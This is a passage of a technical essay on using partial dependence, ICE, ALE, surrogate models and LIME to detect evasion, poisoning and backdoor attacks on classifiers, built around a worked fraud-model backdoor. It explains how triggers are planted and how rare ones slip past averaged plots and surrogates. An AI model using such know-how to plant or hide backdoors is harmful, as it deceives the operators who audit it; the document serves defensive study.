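# Using post-hoc explanations to diagnose attacks on machine-learning models

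## The attacks, the investigator's questions and a worked example

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Many of the models that banks, hospitals and security teams use are classifiers, which take a description of one case, such as a payment, an email or a scan, and put the case in a category. Each item in the description is a feature, such as the amount of a payment, the age of the account or the country of the card. Most classifiers first compute a score, often a number between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses a threshold that turns the score into a decision. With a threshold of 0.5, a payment that scores 0.7 goes to a fraud analyst and one that scores 0.3 goes through.

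A large model computes its score in so many arithmetic steps that nobody can read the reasons from them. Post-hoc explanation methods try to give a readable account by describing how a trained model's output varies with its input, without changing the model. In *SoK*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) reviewed 75 studies that apply such methods to computer security. They found that 58% of the studies helped people, such as malware analysts, act on a model's output, while only 22.3% helped the people who build models to check them. An investigator who suspects an attack is checking a model, and so has fewer studies to draw on.

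### Attacks at use and attacks at training

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) attack taxonomy, sorts attacks partly by whether they happen while the model is training or after it has gone into use.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a deployed model and leaves the model itself alone. The altered input, called an adversarial example, makes the model misclassify or misbehave. Changes to an image can be too small for a person to notice. Attackers have fewer options with payments and program files, because the altered record must still be a possible one and still do its job. Knowing the model's internals helps but isn't necessary. With only query access (the ability to submit inputs and read the predictions), recent techniques typically succeed in under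 1,000 queries. Attackers outside the laboratory may use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the model had marked as uncertain. The attackers had relied on methods such as cropping, masking and blurring.

Attacks during training are called poisoning. The attacker plants or alters training records (data poisoning), or changes the model's parameters or the training process directly (model poisoning). Some poisoning ruins the model, and the usual performance figures tend to expose it without any explanation method. Poisoning is harder to detect when it leaves overall performance alone and changes the output only where the attacker wants. NIST reserves the term "targeted poisoning" for attacks on a few samples the attacker has chosen. A backdoor is more flexible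 because the attacker trains the model to respond to a trigger, which may be a feature value, a visual pattern or a phrase, and can later add that trigger to any input. BadNets (2017), the first published attack of this kind, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a target class. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch in that class.

A backdoor attack therefore requires someone to plant the backdoor, usually through the training data but sometimes through the source code or the model's parameters, and someone to present the trigger later. An investigator may discover either act first.

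Training and use are also less separate than the definitions suggest. Stalla-Bourdillon, Leong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Warning Signs* that some systems retrain periodically on the data they receive in use, so an input can later become training data. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers have exploited this retraining in Gmail's spam filter by sending millions of emails intended to distort what the filter learned.

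### A fraud model with a planted backdoor

The fraud example illustrates the definitions with a model small enough to check by hand. The model scores 1,000 payments on three yes/no features, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. Feature A is a real sign of risk and is present in 500 payments. Features B and C are harmless details that the buyer controls, such as a gift message and a round amount. Each is present in 100 payments, and both are present in 10. The features are independent, so A is present in half of the payments whatever the values of B and C.

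The clean model returns 0.2 + 0.6A, which is 0.8 with the risk sign and 0.2 without it. The tampered model returns the same score unless B and C are both present. That combination is the trigger, and it makes the model return 0. The tampered score is therefore (0.2 + 0.6A) × (1 − B × C).

| A | B | C | Payments | Clean score | Tampered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 405 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
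| 1 | 0 | 0 | 405 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 45 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 45 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 45 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 45 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.8 | 0 |

The clean model's average score is 0.5. The ten payments with the trigger lose a total of 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5 points, which lowers the average to 0.495. At a threshold of 0.5, only the five payments with both A and the trigger get a different decision, because the other five were already below the threshold. The tampered model's accuracy is therefore within half a percentage point of the clean model's. A tester who draws 200 fresh payments with the same frequencies has about a 37% chance of seeing no changed decisions.

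For the attacker, the backdoor works every time, because any fraudulent payment with a gift message and a round amount scores 0. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) includes both properties in its formal definition, which requires that the attack be effective on inputs that carry the trigger and that training on the poisoned data leave performance on clean inputs roughly unchanged. A real attacker would probably want a trigger rarer than one payment in a hundred, since every accidental activation is a chance for someone to notice, but the figure of ten keeps the arithmetic easy.

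Evasion looks different in the same setting. A fraudster who finds a way to hide feature A lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.2, even on the clean model. Nobody has altered the model, so an investigator who inspected it for tampering would correctly find none.

### What the investigator wants to know

*Has this input been manipulated?* Here the investigator has a suspect input and provisionally assumes that the model is sound. They need query access and trusted reference data, meaning records they have good reason to think are genuine. Without those records, they can't tell whether the model's treatment of the suspect input is unusual. The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the model is sound. In the fraud example, a payment with both B and C isn't odd in itself, since ten of the 1,000 have both by chance. It looks suspicious only to someone who already knows how the combination affects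 the score.

*Has someone tampered with the model or its training data?* An investigator may need to ask this without a suspect input, for instance when a company is about to deploy a supplier's model. It helps most to have an earlier model that the investigator trusts, so the two can be compared. When the clean and tampered fraud models score the same 1,000 payments, the scores differ for exactly ten, all of them with B and C. Real comparisons are harder to interpret, because a model retrained on newer data can differ from its predecessor in many places for legitimate reasons, but the differences still give the investigator places to look.

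Whether such a model exists depends on what the operator did beforehand. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance for security reviews, suggests asking early on whether the team could trace a bad record to the moment it entered the dataset, knows what its data normally look like, and could go back to a prior version of the model. Many organisations would have to answer no, and some never had the data. For this reason, TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors that the US intelligence community's research agency started in 2019, concentrated on inspecting finished models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and can see little or none of the training data.

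That leaves queries and whatever reference data the investigator can find. Eight queries cover every combination in the fraud example. With 30 yes/no features there would be more than a billion combinations, too many to try, so the investigator has to rely on methods that summarise the model's behaviour from a manageable number of queries. Such a summary can hide a rare trigger by averaging over it. If none of the reference records contains B and C together, the ten revealing payments are missing. The records may also be untrustworthy if they come from the same source as the poisoned training data.

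*Which part of the input caused this bad output?* The investigator has the input and the output, and can query the model on altered copies of the input. This requires choosing what to put in place of each part removed, and reference data can supply the replacements. Suppose a fraudulent payment with features A, B and C has scored 0. Removing either B or C raises the score to 0.8, while removing A leaves it at 0, so this output depended on B and C together. This finding describes cause and effect within one prediction, and it holds whether or not anybody planted the behaviour. Finding out who planted it, if anyone did, takes further work. Vassilev and colleagues describe one technique for this, poison forensics, which traces an attack detected in service back to the training records responsible.

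### Global and local, model-agnostic and model-specific

A local explanation concerns a single prediction, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Questions about one input or one bad output call for local explanations. Investigating whether someone has tampered with the model mostly calls for global explanations, although local explanations of well-chosen inputs can also help.

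Local and global explanations can both miss the backdoor in the fraud example. Of the 1,000 payments, 810 have neither B nor C. For these, changing any single feature gives the same result in the clean model and the tampered one, so an investigator who explained only these payments, changing one feature at a time, would see nothing wrong. A global average includes the ten payments with the trigger, but combines them with 990 others, which can hide their effect.

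Methods also differ in the access they need. A model-agnostic method uses only inputs and outputs, so it works on any model that accepts queries, including one behind a vendor's interface. Nadeem and colleagues put most post-hoc methods in this group. Model-specific methods use a model's internals, such as a neural network's gradients, unit activity, or weights. Inspecting weights was one of the two main approaches to detection in TrojAI. Reese and colleagues report that it is fast and needs no inputs. They also report that it did best on smaller models when the inspectors had reference models for comparison, and that it was much weaker on large, complex architectures.

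The term "black box" causes some confusion because it has two meanings. Writers on explanation usually use it for a model too complicated to read, such as a neural network, while writers on security usually use it for an attacker who can query the model but knows little or nothing else about it. An investigator may well have full access to a model that is a black box in the first sense.

Attackers can use explanations too. Vassilev and colleagues report that Severi and others used explanation techniques to design small triggers for poisoning malware classifiers, without needing to control the labels of the poisoned records.

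### Why a faithful explanation is not yet evidence of an attack

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model does. A faithful explanation of the fraud model might show that B and C together bring the score to 0, but that finding alone would not be enough to report a backdoor.

A model that nobody tampered with could produce the same eight scores. The shop might run a gift-card scheme for its regular customers, with orders that always have a gift message and a round amount. If no such order in the training data was fraudulent, a model trained honestly on these records could learn the same function as the tampered one. A model-agnostic method uses only inputs and outputs, so with the same settings and reference data it must give the same explanation for both models. Better fidelity doesn't help, because the two models behave identically.

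Khaddaj and colleagues pasted pictures of hats onto cat images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. Adding a hat to other images then pushed the trained model's predictions towards "cat". The poisoned pictures were at least somewhat realistic, and a dataset might contain cats in hats anyway. They also found a trigger that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to an image could be enough to make a model trained on the unmodified ImageNet predict "tennis ball". They conclude that a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack, and that every defence against backdoors makes such assumptions, whether or not its designers state them.

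*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a search for backdoors in models trained on clean data. Natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor were widespread in downloaded image classifiers and in a language model. TrojAI also encountered natural backdoors. Reese and colleagues call them "natural trojans" and give the example of a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker may be able to exploit such a shortcut just like a planted trigger, and Reese and colleagues accept that this blurs the line between a flawed model and an attacked one.

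It may not matter much to the shop at first whether the weakness came from an attacker or from the gift-card scheme. Fraudsters who learn about the gift message and the round amount can use them either way, so the explanation is reason enough to take the model out of service. Accusing someone of an attack requires evidence from outside the model: where the training records with both features came from, whether those gift-card orders really existed, who could edit the data or the code, and whether the model scored the same payments the same way before its last update.

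## Plotting a feature's effect: partial dependence, individual curves and accumulated local effects

An investigator who can query a model can change one feature of a payment, leave the rest alone and see how the score changes. Partial dependence, individual conditional expectation (ICE) and accumulated local effects (ALE) are three model-agnostic ways of doing this across many reference records and plotting the score against the feature's value. They differ mainly in whether they average over the records and how far they move the feature from its real value in each record, and either choice can hide a backdoor.

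### Partial dependence

The oldest of the three comes from Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*. Take n reference records, and let rᵢ stand for every feature of record i except the one under study. If f is the model's score, the partial dependence at the value v is

PD(v) = [f(v, r₁) + f(v, r₂) + … + f(v, rₙ)] / n

To plot partial dependence, the investigator picks a grid of values for the feature. They replace the feature's value in every record with the first grid value, then query the model on all n altered records and average the scores. They repeat this for each remaining value and join the averages with a line.

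Feature B in the fraud example has only two values. With B = 0 in all 1,000 payments, none has the trigger and the average score is 0.5. With B = 1 in all of them, the 100 payments that contain C have the complete trigger and score 0. The other 900 still average 0.5, so the overall average is 900 × 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.45. The plot for C is identical, and the clean model gives a flat line at 0.5 for both features.

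A fall from 0.50 to 0.45 doesn't look like a backdoor. A model that treated gift messages as a weak sign of honesty, and took 0.05 off the score of every payment that had one, would produce the same plot. The fall would stand out more beside a flat plot from an earlier, trusted version of the model, if there is one. The fall equals the average score multiplied by the share of reference records that contain C, so if C appeared in 1% of payments instead of 10%, the fall would be 0.005, and few people would investigate it.

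### Individual curves

In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) plotted one curve per record instead of their average. In this ICE plot, the curve for record i is f(v, rᵢ) at each grid value v. Partial dependence is the average of these curves, so an ICE plot needs no queries beyond those used to compute partial dependence.

For feature B, 900 of the 1,000 curves are flat, half at 0.8 and half at 0.2. The other 100 belong to the payments with C. Fifty of these drop from 0.8 to 0, and fifty drop from 0.2 to 0. The small average fall therefore comes entirely from a tenth of the payments, and a drop to 0 is a much stranger effect for a gift message to have than a slight fall across all payments.

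Curves that start at different heights can be hard to compare. Centred ICE fixes this by subtracting each curve's own value at a chosen starting point v*:

cICEᵢ(v) = f(v, rᵢ) − f(v*, rᵢ)

Goldstein and colleagues recommend starting the curves at the feature's lowest or highest observed value. If they start at B = 0, the 900 flat curves all lie on zero, while 50 curves end at −0.2 and 50 at −0.8. To find out what those 100 payments have in common, they colour each curve by the value of a second feature. In the fraud example, colouring by A separates only the large falls from the small ones, while colouring by C gives every falling curve one colour and every flat curve the other.

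Averaging can hide much larger effects than this one. In a simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, a feature pushed the outcome down with a slope of −5 in half of the cases and up with a slope of +5 in the other half, depending on whether another feature was above zero. The partial dependence plot was almost flat, while the ICE plot showed a cross. They also plotted the slope of each curve, with the standard deviation of the slopes underneath. For the feature that controlled the switch, the slopes varied between curves only within about 0.025 of zero, where the switch was. A trigger that activates above a certain payment amount should produce a similar spike in the standard deviation near that amount.

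If the individual curves aren't parallel, the feature interacts with others in the model. A trigger with two conditions is one such interaction, but many interactions are legitimate. When Goldstein and colleagues modelled a depression trial, the average curve for drug treatment compared with therapy was flat, but individual predictions shifted by up to three points in either direction on a standard symptom scale, depending partly on whether the patient was married.

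They also offer a test for whether such an interaction is more than noise. The analyst creates 19 artificial datasets in which the feature has no interactions, retrains the same algorithm on each, and mixes the real plot with the 19 resulting plots. A viewer who is guessing has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real one. The test needs the training data and the algorithm, which the buyer of a finished model usually lacks. It also checks only whether the interaction exists in the data, so it can't distinguish a legitimate interaction from one that an attacker added by poisoning the dataset.

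### Two features at once

A two-way partial dependence plot fixes two features and averages over all the others. For B and C, the plotted value is 0 when both are present and 0.5 for the other three combinations. The plot shows the full drop because all 1,000 payments altered to have both B and C contain the complete trigger.

Knowing which pair to plot is difficult, because thirty features make 435 pairs. If the attacker had added a third condition, D, also present in a tenth of payments, the two-way plot for B and C would show 0.45 in the corner, an effect as faint as the one in the earlier one-way plot. To see the score reach 0, the investigator would need to plot the right one of 4,060 triples.

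The choice of reference data matters as much as the choice of plot. The table repeats the readings for B, first without the ten triggered payments and then without any payment that contains C.

| Reference data | Partial dependence, B = 0 to B = 1 | ICE curves for B that drop to 0 | Two-way value at B = C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 payments | 0.50 to 0.45 | 100 of 1,000 | 0 |
| 990 payments, none with the trigger | 0.50 to 0.455 | 90 of 990 | 0 |
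| 900 payments, none with C | 0.50 to 0.50 | none | 0, if the investigator adds C = 1 to the grid |

Removing the triggered payments from the data makes almost no difference. Removing every payment with C = 1 makes the one-way plot and all the ICE curves flat. They are still faithful to the model, which ignores B when C is absent. The two-way plot still shows the effect if the analyst includes C = 1 in the grid, but software may not include it automatically. The widely used Python library scikit-learn takes its grid values directly from the data it receives, according to its documentation page *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, so if C is always 0 in those data, the grid won't include C = 1.

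### Queries about records that do not exist

In the middle row of the table, partial dependence finds a trigger, which no reference record contains, by writing B = 1 into the 90 payments that had only C. These altered payments are off-data queries, but they are reasonable, since an order could well have both a gift message and a round amount. Other off-data queries describe things that can't exist. *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that includes both sex and pregnancy. A method that varies pregnancy without regard to sex collects predictions for pregnant men.

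A second example shows how far this can distort a plot. Suppose that the features x1 and x2 always have the same value, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model returns x1, and adds 10 when x1 is above 0.8 and x2 is below 0.2. No real record can meet both conditions. To compute the partial dependence at x1 = 0.9, the investigator sets x1 to 0.9 in every record and leaves x2 unchanged. The model then adds 10 for the fifth of the records with x2 below 0.2, so the average is 0.9 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.9, although every real record with x1 = 0.9 scores 0.9. The plot rises steadily up to 0.8 and then jumps by 2 because the average includes combinations of x1 and x2 that never occur.

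Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, note that the average in a partial dependence plot gives unrealistic records the same weight as realistic ones, even though the model has had little or no training data near them. They also warn that model-agnostic methods will produce a plausible-looking description of any model without showing when something is wrong with it.

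Real models can behave oddly in these empty regions even without an attacker. Training corrects a model's errors on the training records, but its predictions elsewhere depend on the type of model. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests, which average many decision trees, on 200 records with two strongly correlated features, only the first of which affected the outcome. The forests got this about right among the real records. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, the second feature also appeared to matter. A tree has no separate leaf for an empty corner, so it predicts an average of records from one end of the data or the other, and which end it uses depends partly on the irrelevant feature. When neural networks were trained on the same kind of data, their predictions varied much more from one network to the next as the queries moved away from the data.

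This problem arises only when the features are correlated and the model is flexible. Hooker and Mentch show that with an ordinary linear model, partial dependence and ICE return the fitted slope no matter how strongly the features are correlated.

### Accumulated local effects

*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) presents accumulated local effects (ALE), a method designed to avoid querying the model on inputs far from the data. ALE moves the feature in each record only a short distance from its real value. Apley and Jingyu Zhu published a journal version in 2020.

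The investigator first divides the feature's range into K bins with edges z₀, z₁, … up to z_K. For each bin, they take only the records whose real value falls inside it. They query each of these records twice, once with the feature at the bin's upper edge and once at the lower edge, and average the differences:

dₖ = average of [f(zₖ, rᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, rᵢ)] over the records i in bin k

They then add up the averages from the left, and subtract a constant c so that the finished curve averages zero over the data:

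ALE(zₖ) = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ − c

In the second example with ten bins, a record with x1 = 0.85 has its x1 moved only to 0.8 and 0.9. Its x2 stays at 0.85, so the record remains far from meeting the condition for the extra 10. The difference in prediction is 0.1 in every bin, so the ALE plot for x1 is a straight line with a slope of 1. The line for x2 is flat.

Apley uses the term "marginal plot" for a plot that averages the scores of the records near each value without taking differences, and explains why it is misleading. In the second example, a marginal plot of x2 would rise with a slope of 1 because records with a high x2 also have a high x1, even though the effect belongs entirely to x1. Taking differences within the same record avoids this by cancelling whatever the other features contribute.

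Apley tested this on 200 records with two nearly equal features and an outcome of x1 + x2². He fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves. The ALE curves were close to the true straight line and parabola, while partial dependence was very inaccurate at low values, where it relied on the tree's predictions for a region with no records. With neural networks retrained on 50 fresh datasets, ALE was close to the truth every time, but many of the partial dependence plots were too inaccurate to use.

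ALE also needs far fewer model queries than partial dependence. For one feature, ALE takes two queries per record however many bins there are, while partial dependence takes K, the number of grid points. For a pair of features, ALE takes four queries per record and partial dependence takes K². With 1,000 reference records and a 50-point grid for each feature, a two-way plot takes 4,000 queries with ALE and 2.5 million with partial dependence. That difference could be reason enough to choose ALE when an investigator has to query a vendor's model through a metered interface.

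ALE no longer avoids off-data queries when a feature has only two values. The only step for B is from 0 to 1, so one bin holds all 1,000 payments and the average difference is −0.05, the same fall as with partial dependence. After centring, the curve goes from 0.005 to −0.045. With the ten triggered payments removed, ALE still shows a fall of about 0.045, because it makes the same off-data queries as partial dependence.

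A two-way ALE plot takes more care to read because it leaves out each feature's separate effect. When B and C are both present, the plot shows −0.405, but the score is 0. That score is the sum of the average score (0.495), the two separate effects (−0.045 each) and the joint effect (−0.405). Apley gives a similar example from census data, in which the joint effect of age and working hours on predicted income fell as hours increased among 75-year-olds, even though predicted income itself rose.

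### Planted trigger or harmless extrapolation

In the second example, the extra 10 could be a backdoor. Genuine records always have x1 equal to x2, but an attacker who writes their own records can submit 0.9 and 0.1. This would be a good place for a trigger, since no genuine record could set it off by accident. The extra 10 could also be an accident of training, in a region with no data to correct the model. In both cases, partial dependence jumps to 2.9 and the ALE plot is a straight line, because ALE never queries the model in that corner.

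The queries that statisticians advise against can therefore be useful to an investigator. Molnar and colleagues say that extrapolation is a problem when the aim is to learn how a model behaves on realistic data, but can be the right choice when the aim is to learn how sensitive the model is outside that data. Much of the methodological work tries to avoid extrapolation. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes three ways of measuring a feature's importance that reduce or eliminate it, one of which uses restricted ALE designs. These methods should show more accurately how a model treats ordinary customers, but they are a poor choice for finding a trigger that ordinary customers never use.

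ICE plots help show which parts of an effect rest on real records. Goldstein and colleagues put a dot on each curve at the record's actual feature value. In the full fraud data, ten of the 100 falling curves have their dot at the bottom, so the model scored real payments with B = 1 at 0. With the ten triggered payments removed, all the dots on the falling curves are at B = 0, and no real payments support the fall. In a neural network that Goldstein and colleagues trained to predict white wine quality, the curves for low-alcohol wines fell at first and then rose at high pH (low acidity), but the rising stretch had no dots. They attributed the rise to the network carrying over a pattern from stronger wines.

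Hooker and Mentch suggest restricting each ICE curve to the range that the record's other features make plausible, or drawing only that part as a solid line. They could work out this range exactly because they had generated the data, but otherwise estimating it is a separate modelling problem. When diagnosing attacks, it seems better to mark the implausible part of the curve than to cut it off, since the trigger may be there.

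Another option is to plot partial dependence and ALE for the same feature and investigate any large gap between them. In the second example, the gap opens at exactly 0.8. A gap doesn't prove that anything is odd, though. In Apley's example of a model that multiplies two correlated features, partial dependence on either feature is flat and ALE is a parabola. He argues that neither is clearly right when the interaction is that strong.

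With the training data and code, the investigator could also retrain the model several times. Hooker and Mentch's neural networks gave different predictions away from the data, so an effect there that has the same size and location in every retrained network is less likely to be due to chance. This check is only a rough guide, because their random forests made a systematic error in the empty corners, which would also recur after retraining.

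### Grids, curves and bins

These methods can show a feature's effect only at the values where the model is queried. If the trigger is a payment amount between 499.00 and 499.99, a grid from 0 to 1,000 in steps of 50 would miss it, because the grid has no points between 450 and 500. Querying every value that occurs in the reference data, as Goldstein and colleagues do for ICE, would reveal the trigger if any reference payment had such an amount.

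An evenly spaced grid also works poorly when a feature has a few outliers. Molnar and colleagues note that most of the grid then falls in the gap between the outliers and the other values, so the queries are unrealistic even if the features are independent. They note that permuted or randomly sampled values follow the feature's real distribution. Plotting software may also trim the grid, for example to the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles. This makes the plot tidier but leaves out the rare values where a trigger is most likely to be. Anyone checking someone else's plots needs to know what grid was used and whether it included missing values.

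ALE has a similar problem with its bins, because it queries the model only at the bin edges. Apley places the edges so that each bin holds about the same number of records, and used 500 bins for roughly 30,000 people in the census data. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a rule-based prediction framework, uses 20 bins of this kind. With 1,000 payments and 20 bins, the 50 largest payments share the last bin, which might run from 400 to 10,000, so ALE would not query a trigger at exactly 5,000. Bins that are too wide also bring back the off-data queries. With a single bin in the second example, ALE rises by 3 across the range instead of 1. If the bins are too narrow, each contains few records and the averages are noisy. In two-way plots, many cells contain no records. Apley marks these in black, which also shows an investigator which combinations ALE had no records to test.

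A thousand ICE curves on one plot can merge into a solid block of ink. Goldstein and colleagues drew curves for only a fraction of the 5,000 wines. In the fraud example, a random sample of 20 of the 1,000 payments would include at least one with C about 88% of the time, but only about 18% of the time if just ten payments had C. It takes little effort to compute all the curves, list those that change most and draw only a sample.

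Analysts can also choose the records by score. In a notebook on debugging a credit model, Hall (2019) draws curves for the customers with the lowest and highest predictions and for nine customers spaced evenly between them. This would work well in the fraud example with the full data, because the lowest-scoring payment always has the trigger and its score rises sharply when B is removed. It would not have this advantage if the reference data contained no triggered payments.

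For some tree-based models, scikit-learn by default computes partial dependence from the tree's record of how many training examples went down each branch. This is faster, but it uses the reference data only to set the grid and implicitly averages over the training data. An investigator who supplies trusted records may therefore still be averaging over the data they suspect. According to scikit-learn's documentation, the slower "brute" method averages over the supplied records, and it is the only one available for ICE.

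### What security work has done with these plots

Hall's notebook shows how these plots can be used to probe a model for weaknesses. He trained a model to predict default among credit-card customers in Taiwan and plotted the effect of its most important feature, the most recent repayment status. The average predicted chance of default was about 18% for customers who had paid on time, 26% for those one month late and 56% for those two months late, and it stayed at 56% for longer delays. A histogram next to the plot showed that few customers were more than two months late, so Hall treated that part of the plot as low-confidence.

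He also added a value that the data never contained, a missing repayment status. The model's average prediction for it was 16.5%, slightly below the figure for customers who had paid in full, so anyone who could keep that field blank would look like a good risk. He found this by querying the model outside the data. ALE would have missed it because no records had a missing status. Hall adds that an outsider with access to a public prediction service can compute the same curves and use them to plan an attack.

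The weakness was real, but nobody had planted it in the model, which Hall had trained himself. He used the plots to look for ways someone might attack the model later. This does not show that the plots can reveal an attack that has already happened.

Bostic and Walters-Williams (2026), in *Feature Effect Visualization in Cybersecurity*, discuss partial dependence and ICE for intrusion detection and malware analysis. They argue that different kinds of attack may respond differently to the same network feature, and that individual curves would show differences hidden by an average. They recommend combining the two plots in one tool, which scikit-learn already does with a single setting. Their paper reviews the literature and reports no experiment, so it gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

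This is very thin evidence that the plots detect attacks. The fraud example doesn't add to it, because it is only arithmetic on a model with three features and a backdoor with two conditions, and the reader knows from the start which features to plot. The plots are easier to justify once other evidence points to particular features, such as a run of fraudulent orders that all had gift messages. The investigator then has a few curves to draw instead of hundreds, but relying on even a clear result requires assuming that nobody built the model to respond differently to the queries used to draw them.

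## Fitting a simple model to the opaque one: global surrogates and LIME

Partial dependence and similar plots show one or two features at a time, so the investigator has to guess which ones to plot. A surrogate model takes in all the features at once. It is a simple model, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula, that the investigator fits to the opaque model's outputs and then reads in its place. A global surrogate approximates the opaque model across a whole dataset, while LIME, a widely used local method, approximates it around a single input.

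### A surrogate for the whole model

To build a global surrogate, the investigator runs the reference data through the opaque model, records the scores, and trains the simple model to predict them. The true outcomes, such as which payments were fraudulent, play no part, because the aim is to copy the model along with its mistakes. The investigator keeps some records out of the training and measures fidelity on those, since a large tree could simply memorise the rest. A common measure is R-squared:

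R² = 1 − (sum of squared differences between surrogate and model) / (sum of squared differences between the model's scores and their average)

A value of 1 means the surrogate reproduces every score, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the average score. If the decisions matter more than the scores, the investigator can count how often the two models' scores fall on the same side of the threshold.

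O'Reilly's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security* recommends that owners fit surrogates to their own models as a security exercise. It suggests looking at how accurate different types of surrogate become, the trends in a linear surrogate's coefficients, how many people fall into each branch of a tree, and which rules would let someone impersonate a favoured customer. Outsiders can also fit surrogates. In a later notebook, Hall (2020) plays an attacker who guesses how each feature is distributed, simulates 10,000 customers, submits them to a credit model and fits a tree to the scores. He describes the tree as a rough approximation of the model.

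In the fraud example, the best single-split tree splits on A. It predicts 0.792 for payments with the risk sign and 0.198 for the rest. Its R-squared is 0.963, and it makes the same decision as the tampered model for 99.5% of payments. These figures use the same 1,000 payments for fitting and testing, but fresh payments with the same frequencies would give much the same result. A reader of the tree would conclude that the model uses only A, which is true of the clean model but not of the tampered one.

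High average fidelity is therefore no evidence that the surrogate captures rare behaviour. If the reference data lack the ten triggered payments, which are the evidence of the backdoor, the single split reproduces every remaining score and R-squared rises to exactly 1, although the backdoor still works. The original tree has an R-squared of only 0.27 when tested once on each of the eight possible combinations of A, B and C.

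A larger surrogate may not help. A tree with three levels of splits can reproduce the tampered model exactly, but the second split, on B or C among the payments with A, raises R-squared by only 0.003. Many tree-fitting programs can skip splits with such a small gain or avoid creating a leaf for as few as five payments. A linear surrogate fits slightly better than the single split, with an R-squared of 0.968. It gives A a weight of +0.594 and B and C weights of −0.05 each, the same small decrease that partial dependence showed.

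The tree may also change when the data change. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) cites earlier work documenting this instability in trees used for global interpretation. It makes sense to fit several trees to different samples and put more trust in the splits that recur, although a split on a rare trigger may well not recur.

### Listing the disagreements

The investigator can learn more from the surrogate by looking at where it fails. They subtract its prediction from the model's score for each record and sort the records by the size of the gap. In the fraud example, five payments have a gap of 0.792, five have a gap of 0.198, and no other gap exceeds 0.008. All ten of these payments have both B and C. Listing only the changed decisions would find only the five with the larger gap.

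With more features, the common factor may be hard to spot by eye. The investigator can then label each record by whether the models disagree on it and fit a second tree to the labels. In this example, that tree would split on B and then on C, isolating the trigger.

A list from a real model would be much longer, and most of its entries would be harmless, because a short tree leaves out a lot of legitimate detail. A group of records that share an unusual combination of values, with all the gaps in the same direction, deserves more attention than scattered errors. An empty list doesn't prove the model is safe, because the reference data may contain no triggered records, or the surrogate may be flexible enough to have copied the backdoor. In the second case the surrogate contains the backdoor's rule, but a tree with hundreds of branches may be little easier to read than the original model.

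Comparison with a benchmark model avoids the copying problem, because the benchmark isn't trained on the opaque model's outputs and so can't have learned a backdoor from them. O'Reilly suggests keeping a transparent benchmark, trained on trusted data, and scoring each new record with both models. If the scores differ too much, the operator records the incident and either sends the case to an analyst or uses the benchmark's score instead. But the scores will also differ wherever the more complex model is simply better.

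The gaps can be large. In the same notebook, Hall altered eight of 30,000 credit records and relabelled those customers, who had defaulted, as good payers. An earlier model trained on unpoisoned data gave the altered records a 55% to 60% chance of default, while the model trained on the poisoned data gave them 13% to 25%. An investigator, unlike Hall, would not know which eight records to compare.

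### How LIME works

An investigator with one suspicious output needs to know how the model behaves around that input, and a surrogate for the whole dataset may be poor there. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) for this purpose. The method has five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. A row of 1s and 0s records which parts are present in any variant, so the original input is all 1s.
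2. Create many variants, often thousands, by removing parts at random.
3. Query the model on every variant.
4. Give each variant a weight that depends on how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the scores, with only a few parts allowed a non-zero coefficient.

Those coefficients, which users also call weights, are the explanation. Formally, LIME chooses the simple model g, from a family G, that minimises

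L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L(f, g, π) is the sum over all variants of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]²

and π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f is the opaque model, x the original input, z a variant and z′ its row of 1s and 0s. D is a distance, and the kernel width σ controls how fast a variant's influence falls with distance from the original. Ω penalises complexity, and in the linear version it allows at most K parts to have a nonzero coefficient. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues select them with the lasso, a regression method that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refit the coefficients by least squares.

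For text, the parts are distinct words, and the distance is usually the cosine distance between documents. For images, a segmentation program groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into superpixels, and removing a superpixel means painting it grey. The choice of parts limits what LIME can find. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no set of present and absent superpixels can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME would have the same difficulty locating a trigger that tinted the whole image.

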